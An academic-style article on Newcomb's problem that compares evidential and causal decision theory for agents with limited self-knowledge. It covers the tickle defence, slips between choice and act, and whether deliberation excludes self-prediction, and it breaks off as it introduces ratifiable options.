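# Decision theory for nonideal agents: dispositions and self-knowledge in Newcomb's problem

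## Newcomb's problem and the ideal agent

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which a predictor has already rewarded or penalised an agent for a choice the agent has yet to make. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. It has since been a standard test case in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Philosophers usually answer it for an ideal agent, who knows their own beliefs, desires, options and decision rule, reasons without effort or error, and does whatever they decide to do. No real agent is like this, so an answer that is right for an ideal agent may not be right for real ones.

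### The two boxes

The agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable, but does not know which forecast it made.

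| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's own version both boxes were opaque, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that this makes no difference to the structure. Other details do matter. Nozick stipulated that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will let a random event decide, so the agent can't avoid the problem by tossing a coin. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds several conditions that most writers leave unstated. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might influence the forecast. The agent also cares only about the money and plays only once, so nobody one-boxes to build a reputation for the next round.

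The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whichever forecast the predictor made, so it is said to dominate. The argument for one-boxing is that someone who one-boxes will very probably get $1 million, while someone who two-boxes will very probably get only $1,000. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on letters about the puzzle from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing, and most of the others came from readers who thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers have not agreed either, and Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

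### Two ways to calculate

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The usual simplification here is that utility rises in proportion to money, so dollars can stand in for it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. An agent's decision situation consists of their actual credences, utilities and available acts.

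The dispute is over which probability to use as the weight. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her argument has the same form as the dominance argument for two-boxing, and it is plainly bad, because studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces the whole disagreement to an ambiguity in "independent". Evidential decision theorists require that the act not change the probability of the state, while causal decision theorists require only that the act have no causal influence on it. Both kinds of independence fail in the student's case, but in Newcomb's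 problem the contents of the opaque box depend on the act evidentially and not causally.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility, using probabilities conditional on the act. For an act A and a set of mutually exclusive states S that cover every possibility,

EDT: expected utility of A = Σ Cr(S | A) × u(A & S)

where u is utility and Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S on the supposition that they do A, that is, Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A).

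Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility, counting only what the act can causally affect. It comes in several versions, of which the best known is from David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981. Lewis weighted outcomes by credences in what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The formula is

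CDT: expected utility of A = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

Only two dependency hypotheses are relevant in Newcomb's problem: the opaque box holds $1 million whichever option I take, or it is empty whichever option I take. Earlier versions of causal decision theory, such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper's, instead use credences in counterfactuals like "if I were to two-box, I would get $1,000". Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sets out the assumptions under which these versions agree with Lewis's, and Newcomb's problem satisfies them.

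Gallow's exposition also shows how similar the two theories are. If an evidential theorist takes Lewis's dependency hypotheses as the states, the EDT formula differs from the CDT formula only in using Cr(K | A) instead of Cr(K). Unlike CDT, EDT therefore counts the act as evidence about how the world already is. Lewis objected that this amounts to "managing the news".

### The calculations at 90 percent accuracy

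Let R be the accuracy of the predictor, the probability that the forecast matches the choice, and let it be the same for either choice. Schmidtz and Wright work the evidential calculation at R = 0.9:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore one-boxes, and by a wide margin.

Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

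The value of p depends on how likely the agent thinks they are to one-box, as well as on the predictor's accuracy. With R at 0.9, an agent who is sure they will two-box has a p of 0.1, and values one-boxing at $100,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An agent who is sure they will one-box has a p of 0.9, and values the options at $900,000 and $901,000. So an agent's opinion of themselves can change both causal values by $800,000, while the difference between them stays at $1,000. The evidential calculation instead uses a separate probability for each option, the one the agent would have if they had just learned that they were going to take it. The whole $800,000 therefore appears in that calculation as a difference between the options.

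### How accurate the predictor must be

Popular accounts often describe a predictor who is almost never wrong. The conflict between the theories needs nothing of the sort. Under EDT one-boxing comes out ahead when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000, so R must exceed 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. The predictor only has to beat a coin toss by slightly more than one case in two thousand. Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same figure, and Nozick noted that it holds only if utility is linear in money over this range. The threshold is so low because the opaque prize is a thousand times the transparent one. In general, it equals one half plus the smaller prize divided by twice the larger, so with $500,000 in the transparent box it would rise to 0.75.

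The figure also depends on what "accuracy" means. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people two-box, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. This predictor is right in 90 percent of cases but has no skill. Nobody who one-boxes finds any money, so EDT also favours taking both boxes. The evidential calculation requires the probability of the forecast given each choice. Isaac Levi made a similar point in 1975, and Neal, like most writers, addresses it by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If the two accuracies differ, EDT favours one-boxing as long as they add up to more than 1.001.

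Neal also infers that if modest predictive accuracy is enough, a Newcomb problem requires only someone who can exploit ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose, not a supernatural being or imaginary technology.

### Why the numbers do not settle it

Both theorists accept each other's arithmetic. Nozick distrusted the evidential calculation mainly because of a parallel case. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The same gene inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be a sign that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice of career cannot change who his father was. But he cautioned that whatever makes this case clear and Newcomb's problem puzzling may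 also be a reason to decide them differently, and that anyone who offers the parallel should explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder.

One-boxers reply that they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, in a problem where money is all that anyone wants. Schwarz's chapter compares this with the observation that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, which is no reason to think that a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers were lucky to have a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. This is a good answer to one-boxers if the question is what to do once the boxes are full, but it has less force if the question is what sort of person it is best to be when the predictor examines you.

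Both calculations also assume that the agent is certain how the set-up works. Schmidtz and Wright would two-box if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, and one-box if they could not rule such influence out. Lewis's formula supports this. If an agent gives credence c to the hypothesis that the choice determines the contents, so that one-boxing brings about the million and two-boxing the empty box, the causal value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by c × $1,000,000 − $1,000. So a follower of CDT will one-box if c is more than one in a thousand. The standard problem therefore includes the stipulation that the agent has no such doubts.

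### What the ideal agent has that people lack

The remaining assumptions concern the agent.

| The ideal agent | What dropping the assumption puts in question |
|---|---|
| knows their own credences and utilities | whether the choice tells the agent something about themselves, and through that about the forecast |
| knows their own options | which acts the agent should be comparing at all |
| knows their own decision rule | whether the agent can foresee the choice before making it |
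| reasons without cost or error | whether maximising expected utility is still a fair demand |
| carries out what they decide | whether to judge an option by what it would bring or by what the agent would really go on to do |
| arrives with no earlier mistakes | whether to judge the act from where the agent now stands or to count the mistakes against it |

These shortfalls are ordinary. *Bounded Rationality*, a later chapter of Schwarz's textbook, offers £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts that any reader already believes, and an agent whose credences obeyed the probability calculus would be confident of it at once. The same chapter mentions people who walk along the highway because the nicer route through the park never occurs to them. Philosophers accept that people have such limits but, according to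 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, disagree about whether, and how far, these limits should shape a theory of rationality.

Paul Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, defends idealisation as a form of experimental control. Boyle's law, for example, relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. When the temperature varies, a more general law applies, but greater volume still tends to lower the pressure. A good idealisation, in his account, holds some factors fixed without changing how the others work. By that test, most entries in the table look harmless, since one would expect a tired or hurried agent to require some allowance, not a different theory.

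Self-knowledge complicates the use of EDT because the agent's evidence about themselves is an input to the calculation, so changing it can change the result directly. Suppose the predictor works from the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who already knows those beliefs and desires may learn nothing more about the forecast from the choice itself; philosophers say that the knowledge screens off the evidence. The 0.9 in the evidential calculation may then be wrong for the ideal agent the theory describes. Neal's conditions rule this out by stipulating that nothing the agent knows alters the probability of a correct forecast, given the choice. A fully self-aware agent may be unable to satisfy that condition.

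### Act, decision, intention, disposition, precommitment

Once agents can fail to do what they decide, or can prepare for a choice in advance, it matters whether we are calling a decision, an intention, an act, a disposition or a precommitment rational. Suppose someone notices at breakfast that the soap has run out and decides to buy some on the way home. Her decision is an event that ends deliberation. It produces an intention, a state that lasts through the day and shapes other plans, such as which way to walk. Buying the soap is the act. She can make the decision and keep the intention but still come home without soap. If she buys a new bar whenever the old one runs low, she has a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, which may operate on a given day without any decision. If she gives a flatmate $20 at breakfast, which the flatmate keeps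 if she comes home without soap, she has made a precommitment, a step taken in advance that removes or penalises a later option.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts and from doing something intentionally. Only the first kind matters here. Bratman (1987) treats such intentions as elements of partial plans, which serve as inputs to further reasoning. This fits the soap buyer, who settles on the shop and then thinks about the route.

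A decision also differs from a prediction about oneself, although both give the agent a view of what they will do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control the volunteer's thoughts. The neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, and the volunteer believes them. The volunteer now predicts a walk on good evidence but has not decided to take one, because a decision would rest on reasons for walking.

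In Newcomb's problem the act is taking one box or two. The predictor cannot observe the act in advance, so it has to rely on what exists beforehand, which may include an intention or a disposition. A precommitment changes the payoffs. If an agent has signed away $2,000 in the event of two-boxing, then two-boxing yields $999,000 against $1,000,000 for one-boxing if the box is full, and a loss of $1,000 against nothing if it is empty. One-boxing now dominates, so causal decision theory recommends it. A disposition to one-box leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the agent still faces the original problem at the moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also restricts the rule of maximising utility to options that the agent can adopt immediately and at will, and few people can acquire a lasting disposition that way.

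### Standards and procedures

A standard is used to evaluate decisions, and a procedure is a method for reaching them. "Choose an act with the highest expected utility" is a standard. Weirich gives "Reflect before an important decision" as an example of a procedure. Moral philosophers make the same distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) discusses Fred Feldman's suggestion that any moral theory needs both if it gives weight to facts an agent may not know.

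*Bounded Rationality* argues that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, not how to arrive at them. People who object that nobody can calculate expected utilities all day are mistaking this standard for a procedure. By the standard itself, it is often better not to calculate. If working out whether to turn left or right takes time and effort, simply turning one way or the other generally has a higher expected utility. Following habits and sticking to existing plans may be quite efficient ways to meet the standard.

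A choice can also meet the standard even when the agent makes it for a bad reason. In a review of Weirich's 2004 book *Realistic Decision Theory*, Morton (2005) describes an investor who has ample evidence of a coming crash but sells because of an ominous horoscope. Weirich calls the choice right but the decision flawed, using "decision" for the whole process that leads to the choice.

Weirich holds that an agent's limits affect the standard for evaluating decisions as well as the procedures for making them. He does not require a decision that maximises utility if the agent cannot identify one, or if the stakes do not justify the effort of finding it. If an easy and reliable method is available, however, the agent loses this excuse and the standard rises again. Newcomb's problem adds a complication, because a predictor who examines the agent beforehand may be responding to the procedure the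 agent is going to use, while the standard is applied after the boxes are filled and ranks only the two acts. A causal decision theorist can therefore hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box.

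## How self-knowledge changes the evidence a choice gives

EDT favours one-boxing only if the choice tells the agent something new about the forecast. The philosopher Ellery Eells built a defence of EDT on this point in 1981 and 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to reach the causal theorist's answer with a simpler theory that kept causation out of the rule of choice. His argument works for an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires, and most of the objections concern agents who lack this self-knowledge.

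### The tickle defence

In Nozick's example, a man fears that he has a fatal gene, which inclines its carriers towards scholarship, presumably by making them want to be scholars. But the man already knows how much he wants to be a scholar. If he feels that desire, he has his evidence that he carries the gene, and choosing baseball instead would not make it less likely. Philosophers call a felt sign like this a "tickle". *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) gives a more literal example, in which the agent's little finger tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. An agent who feels the tickle knows that the money is there, whatever they then choose.

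Newcomb's problem involves no such feeling. Eells proposed that a rational agent's own beliefs and desires can take its place. A proposition that describes them is now called a "metatickle".

1. The choice and the forecast match reliably although neither causes the other, so some earlier fact about the agent causes both.
2. In a rational agent, this common cause affects the choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one option look best.
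3. The agent accepts step 2 and knows what their beliefs and desires are.
4. The choice therefore tells the agent nothing more about the common cause, and so nothing more about the forecast.
5. The million is then equally probable whichever option the agent takes, and two-boxing adds $1,000. EDT recommends two-boxing.

Step 4 is a case of screening off. A falling barometer is a sign of low pressure, and low pressure brings storms, but someone who has measured the pressure directly learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. In the same way, if R is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, then

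Cr(million | one-box & R) = Cr(million | two-box & R)

EDT then makes the same calculation as CDT. The predictor may still be right about 90 percent of people in general, but this agent's knowledge does not meet Neal's condition.

### How much self-knowledge it takes

A made-up example shows how much the agent has to know. Suppose that the predictor checks people for a trait T, fills the box for everyone who has it and leaves the box empty for everyone else. Of the people with T, 90 percent one-box, and of the people without it, 10 percent do. The agent knows these figures but is not sure whether they have T. If t is their credence that they do, then

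Cr(T | one-box) = 0.9t / (0.9t + 0.1(1 − t))

Cr(T | two-box) = 0.1t / (0.1t + 0.9(1 − t))

The million is there exactly when the agent has T. EDT therefore favours one-boxing if the probability of having T given one-boxing exceeds the probability of having T given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

| Credence in T | Cr(T given one-boxing) | Cr(T given two-boxing) | Difference | EDT recommends |
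|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | one-boxing |
| 0.9 | 0.9878 | 0.5 | 0.4878 | one-boxing |
| 0.99 | 0.9989 | 0.9167 | 0.0822 | one-boxing |
| 0.999 | 0.99989 | 0.99107 | 0.0088 | one-boxing |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.99910 | 0.0009 | two-boxing |

If the agent's credence that they have T is 0.5, the expected values are the familiar $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At a credence of 0.999, one-boxing still leads by about $7,800. The recommendation switches to two-boxing at about 0.99989, when the agent sees roughly one chance in 8,900 that they lack T. An agent who thinks they lack T must be just as sure of that before the recommendation switches.

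Introspection is unlikely to make an agent certain enough of having T for EDT to favour two-boxing. Suppose an agent is 50% confident that they have T, then takes a personality test for it that is right 99 times in 100. A positive result raises their confidence to 99%, but EDT still favours one-boxing by more than $81,000. Two-boxing would still be strong evidence that they lack T, because someone with T is unlikely to two-box.

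The threshold depends on the prizes and the strength of the trait. If the transparent box held $100,000, a credence of about 0.988 in their own type would be enough for the agent to two-box. With the original prizes and a weaker trait, where 60 percent of the one-boxing type and 40 percent of the other type one-box, the agent could allow a chance of about one in 830 that they are wrong about their type. If those rates were 99 and 1 percent, they could allow only about one in 99,000. The more closely the trait goes with the choice, the better the agent has to know themselves before EDT favours two-boxing.

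Eells is right about the limiting case, since the difference disappears when the agent is certain. But an agent who is slightly less than certain can get the opposite recommendation. So perfect self-knowledge fails Weirich's test for a good idealisation here.

### Agents who do not know, or do not follow, their motives

Lewis replied to the defence in the same 1981 paper that set out his version of CDT. He granted that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, provided that full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also be useful to partly rational agents, who may well be in what he called a "moderate Newcomb problem". Some of them cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act, and others act partly under the influence of something other than their beliefs and desires.

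Both groups fit the example. A woman who is unsure how much she minds giving up $1,000 might have a credence in T of 0.9 or 0.99, well below the threshold. A man who tends to grab things on impulse may know his beliefs and desires perfectly and be no better off, because the predictor may have noticed his impulsiveness. Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, also doubts that EDT works correctly for such agents, and defends a form of causal decision theory. Eells saw some merit in this objection. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes his remark that a decision theory should ideally "be applicable to less sophisticated agents".

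Huttegger answers Lewis by pointing out that CDT is demanding too. To have credences in dependency hypotheses, an agent must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which nonideal agents may find too hard. This is true, but it does not help much in Newcomb's problem. Once agents accept that their choice cannot affect the boxes, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead under CDT, whatever they think of themselves. CDT therefore gives the same answer to people with good and bad self-knowledge, while EDT may give them opposite answers.

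Huttegger's other reply is that to compare two theories as guides, one should compare the best version of each and treat the question of who can use them separately. An agent also cannot take guidance from a decision theory without some access to the beliefs and desires that go into it. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that this access need not be conscious or articulate, since a person who has unconscious beliefs can have unconscious beliefs about them.

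This seems a fair way to compare theories for ideal agents, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question. A partly self-aware agent can still use EDT. If the agent's credence in T is 0.99, EDT recommends one-boxing. If Eells thinks two-boxing is right for this agent too, he needs a further argument.

### Knowing the motives but not the rule

Evidential decision theorists who favour one-boxing don't need the tickle defence, and Horwich, who is one of them, argued against it. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), he rejects CDT because it is complex, has an arbitrary bias about time, allows situations in which every possible act is irrational, and separates what people ought to do from what they ought to hope for. In a 1987 book, he argued against Eells that agents may know that their choice comes from their beliefs and desires without knowing how. In particular, they may doubt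 that they choose by maximising expected utility.

Two people with the same credences and utilities could choose differently because one follows EDT and the other follows CDT. Let T now be the tendency to follow EDT, and suppose the predictor tests for it. An agent who can list all their beliefs and desires, but gives even odds to having T, is back in the top row of the table, so their choice is still strong evidence about the million.

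An agent who knows their beliefs, desires and decision rule, and trusts themselves to follow that rule, can work out what they will do, so their credence in doing anything else is zero. But the EDT formula uses Cr(S | A), which means dividing by the credence in A, so the value of an option the agent is sure to reject is undefined. The defence therefore needs an agent who knows enough about the causes of the choice to screen it off, but is still slightly unsure what the choice will be. Eells tried to answer Horwich's objection with a dynamic version of the defence, in which the agent learns about their own inclinations while deliberating.

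### Slips between choosing and acting

Even if the agent's choice is no evidence about the forecast, EDT evaluates acts rather than choices, and someone who chooses one option may do the other. Armendt bases his objection in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) on this difference.

Armendt's example, from Bas van Fraassen, is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. They know they think alike, so each takes their own choice as a sign of the other's. Armendt is willing to grant that self-knowledge would remove this evidence. Van Fraassen's version adds that either prisoner might fail to carry out a choice, and that their tendencies to slip are correlated. These slips do not come from the prisoners' beliefs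 and desires, so knowing those beliefs and desires cannot screen off the correlation. If one prisoner chooses to confess and somehow stays silent, that is a sign the other has stayed silent too, and EDT again favours silence.

A similar problem arises with the two boxes, and very little slipping is enough to cause it. Suppose that a quirk of the nerves pulls the agent's hand either towards one box or towards both, and that the predictor forecasts whichever act it pulls towards. The agent gives even odds to each direction of the pull and to each choice. The pull does not influence the choice, but it overrides 1 percent of the choices that go against it. The probability of the million is then 0.505 given the act of one-boxing and 0.495 given the act of two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at $505,000 and two-boxing at $496,000, so it recommends one-boxing, as it would at any rate of slipping above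 one in a thousand.

Armendt identifies a condition that would rule out such cases, which he calls "symmetric fallibility". For each possible forecast, and given the agent's beliefs and desires, the agent must think they are as likely to choose one box and take two as to choose two and take one. The slips then cancel, so each act is exactly as probable given the forecast as the matching choice, and the screening off carries over from choice to act. He accepts that a rational person should expect to slip sometimes, but sees no reason why they must expect their slips to cancel.

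Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend a condition of this kind. They had given up Eells's earlier assumption that a common cause makes its effects independent of one another, and based their defence of EDT on the nature of rational deliberation instead. They argue that standards of rational decision are inappropriate when an agent expects the act to match the outcome however the deliberation goes. If the agent expects this only to some extent, the standards are inappropriate to the same extent, and EDT's mistakes there count little against it.

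Armendt agrees about the extreme case, where the agent can end up doing only one thing. He denies that anything similar follows for milder cases, and the example of the nervous quirk supports him. In that example, the agent does what they chose at least 99 percent of the time, so deliberation is clearly worthwhile, but the slips are still enough to change EDT's recommendation.

Sobel thinks van Fraassen's version of the case is implausible, because something like a stroke is typically what stops a person from acting on a final decision, and no one expects two prisoners to have strokes at the same time. But he agrees that a case only has to be possible to test a theory. David Papineau also accepted, in 2001, that screening off does not always bring EDT into line with CDT.

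### The right answer for the wrong reason

Sobel's further objection applies even if screening off succeeds completely. A woman in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice, if and only if there is some to buy. And she is nearly sure that she is so suggestible that she will go to buy some if and only if the word flashes. A wasted trip would be the worst outcome. Since there is almost certainly no popcorn, she should stay in her seat.

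For her, though, going would be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT favours going. Sobel asks what happens when she takes this recommendation into account. She becomes more confident that she will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. Suppose she ends up nearly sure of popcorn whatever she does. Her act is then no longer evidence about the popcorn, just as Eells wanted, but EDT still favours going. In Newcomb's problem, a mistaken credence about the opaque box would do no harm at this point, because two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty. In the popcorn case neither option dominates, so a mistaken credence can lead her to choose the worse one.

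Eells (1989), in *The popcorn problem*, argues that Sobel's case is not a genuine counterexample. One doubtful step is the woman's growing confidence that there is popcorn. The signal is supposed to explain why a suggestible person gets up, but it does not explain why someone gets up after calculating expected utilities. If she can tell that the calculation is moving her, she has no reason to treat her inclination to get up as a sign of popcorn, and she can follow EDT and stay seated. If she cannot tell, Sobel's case looks much stronger.

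Sobel later concluded, in a 1994 book, that even when EDT gives the right recommendation, it does not do so for the right reason. The example of trait T shows what he could have meant. If a moment of self-doubt lowers an agent's credence in T from 0.9999 to 0.999, EDT switches to favouring one-boxing. But nothing about the boxes has changed, and the agent still cannot affect what is in them, which is the causal theorist's reason for two-boxing.

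Huttegger thinks causal theorists have a similar problem. An agent who follows CDT may also suspect that hidden factors influence their decisions, and in that case they "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". But Huttegger's worry is about what causes the agent's choice, while Sobel's is about what makes the option better. If two-boxing is right because the contents are beyond the agent's control, Sobel's criticism seems correct. A committed one-boxer can accept the change, since on their view the agent's choice did become better evidence that the million is there.

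### Trying to do without self-knowledge

Some philosophers have tried to keep Eells's conclusion without requiring the agent to know so much. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test in which the agent hypothetically holds fixed the feature responsible for the misleading correlation. Where the test shows that EDT would mislead, the agent replaces the conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal. In the example, the agent would first suppose that they have T, in which case the box is full, and then that they lack it, in which case the box is empty. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under either supposition, so the agent needs no opinion about whether they have T.

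This recommends two-boxing to all the agents Lewis was worried about. But the test also depends on what is causally independent of what, so it brings back the causal information Eells hoped to leave out. The calculation is the same as Lewis's, with T and its absence as the two dependency hypotheses.

Burgess (2004) argues in *The Newcomb problem* that the usual value of $900,000 for one-boxing relies on evidence the agent would have only if they one-boxed. According to Burgess, agents should calculate expected values using only the evidence available during deliberation, and these values always favour two-boxing. However, EDT, as usually defined, tells agents to use their credences on the supposition that they perform the act. An evidentialist who favours one-boxing can therefore reply that Burgess has changed the rule.

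Huttegger discusses Frank Ramsey's more general claim that a person's present choice is never evidence about the past for that person at that moment, although it may be for other people, or for the same person later. If Ramsey was right, EDT favours two-boxing however little the agent knows about themselves. But it is hard to see why an agent who knows the statistics for T, and has no idea whether they have it, should think the statistics apply to everyone's choice but their own.

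### Where EDT and CDT still disagree

Huttegger argues, more modestly than Ramsey, that EDT and CDT agree in Newcomb's problem for agents who act with integrity, meaning that their choice depends purely on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they regard as correct. His argument uses a model of how these agents' credences change as they deliberate. The theories can still disagree if an agent believes that the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in that belief, but he thinks it puts the agent in an uncomfortable position, because they expect something other than their reasons to influence what they do.

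Many ordinary shortcomings do not lead to this disagreement. A hurried agent who makes arithmetic mistakes may get no evidence about the forecast from their choice, as long as the predictor has not detected what causes the mistakes. The same is true of an agent who sometimes takes the wrong box by accident, if the accidents are equally common in both directions and unrelated to the forecast.

EDT and CDT still disagree when the predictor's forecast depends on something agents cannot see in themselves, such as the real strength of a desire, an impulse, the rule they actually follow or a tendency to slip. With the standard prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing if this hidden factor makes the million more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by just over 0.001. Few people could claim to know their own character well enough to give odds of 8,900 to 1 on it. If the predictor uses a trait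 like T, EDT will therefore recommend one-boxing to nearly everyone, while CDT will recommend taking both boxes.

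## How self-prediction develops during deliberation

People often have some idea of what they will choose before they choose. In Newcomb's problem, that idea is evidence about the forecast, so it affects how much money the agent expects to find. It also changes as the agent deliberates. Someone who notices that they are becoming persuaded by the argument for two-boxing should become less confident that the opaque box is full. The tickle defence describes an agent who already knows their own mind, but a real agent has to gain that self-knowledge by deliberating and may not succeed.

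### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have credences about their own choice. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this view with an argument about betting. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee prefers tea, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, since she can choose the tea she wanted anyway and collect. If the highest price she will pay measures her credence, she is certain that she will choose tea. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility for her and so, Levi says, no longer one of her options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so her options would only include acts she already found acceptable, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

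Levi says that credences about one's own options are useless for deliberation, because an agent who used them to calculate expected values would run into this problem. He does not say that they are incoherent.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) objected that an agent who doubts whether they will do something may be wary of betting on it. Levi replied that buying the bet and choosing tea is a single option, and that nobody has an option unless they are sure they would carry it out if they chose it. This is reasonable to assume of an ideal agent, but someone who sometimes reaches for the wrong cup can't be sure of this and might sensibly refuse to pay $9.99. Even for the ideal agent, the argument may show only that bets are a bad way to measure credences about one's own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the bet to a thermometer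 that warms or cools the liquid it is measuring.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. In his description, the agent knows how probable each choice is given each forecast. EDT requires the probability of each forecast given each choice. To work that out, the agent also needs a credence in the forecasts, which commits them to a credence in their own choice. If they think it 60 percent likely that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and each forecast is right 90 percent of the time, they must give one-boxing a credence of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. Neal's version instead stipulates the predictor's accuracy given each choice. Frank Ramsey thought that people can have a credence in one thing given a second without any definite credence in the second. If he was right, an agent can apply EDT to Neal's version without predicting their own choice.

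Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the arguments from betting, empty choice rules, agency and decision theory itself. He also suggests several uses for credences about one's options. According to Vavova's summary in a reply, he thinks Levi's thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, goes further in papers from 2002 and 2007, arguing that agents need these credences to understand themselves as the causes of what they do. But he admits that the credences are peculiar. If a man has ordered the fish on his last fifty visits to a restaurant, an observer should expect him to order it again. While the man reads the menu, however, he can set this record aside, because if he becomes convinced that he will decide on the steak, his conviction will make itself true. Under what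 Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis, agents who regard themselves as free need not match their beliefs about their own acts to the evidence they had beforehand.

The thesis has limits that matter for nonideal agents. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes a footnote in which Joyce restricts it to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and whose performance depends only on the decision. The man with the menu cannot ignore his record when he predicts next week's dinner. It seems that an agent whose hand sometimes goes to the wrong box also cannot ignore how often this happens. Joyce also rejects any inference from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this".

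Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Both accept that a deliberating agent forms an intention without first collecting evidence about what they will do. Joyce counts the intention as partly a belief, while Levi, like Ramsey, keeps intentions and beliefs apart. Liu and Price seem right as far as Newcomb's problem is concerned, because what matters there is whether an agent can notice that they are leaning towards one option and treat this as a clue to the forecast. They allow that even on Ramsey's view, an agent can form a credence about the act once they have partly formed an intention.

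### Ratifiable options

An agent can take account of self-prediction by asking how it would evaluate its options once it had decided. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, proposed that agents should make only ratifiable decisions. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when the agent supposes that it has chosen that option.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable option, because an agent who is sure they will one-box still values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing, as does an agent who is sure they will two-box.

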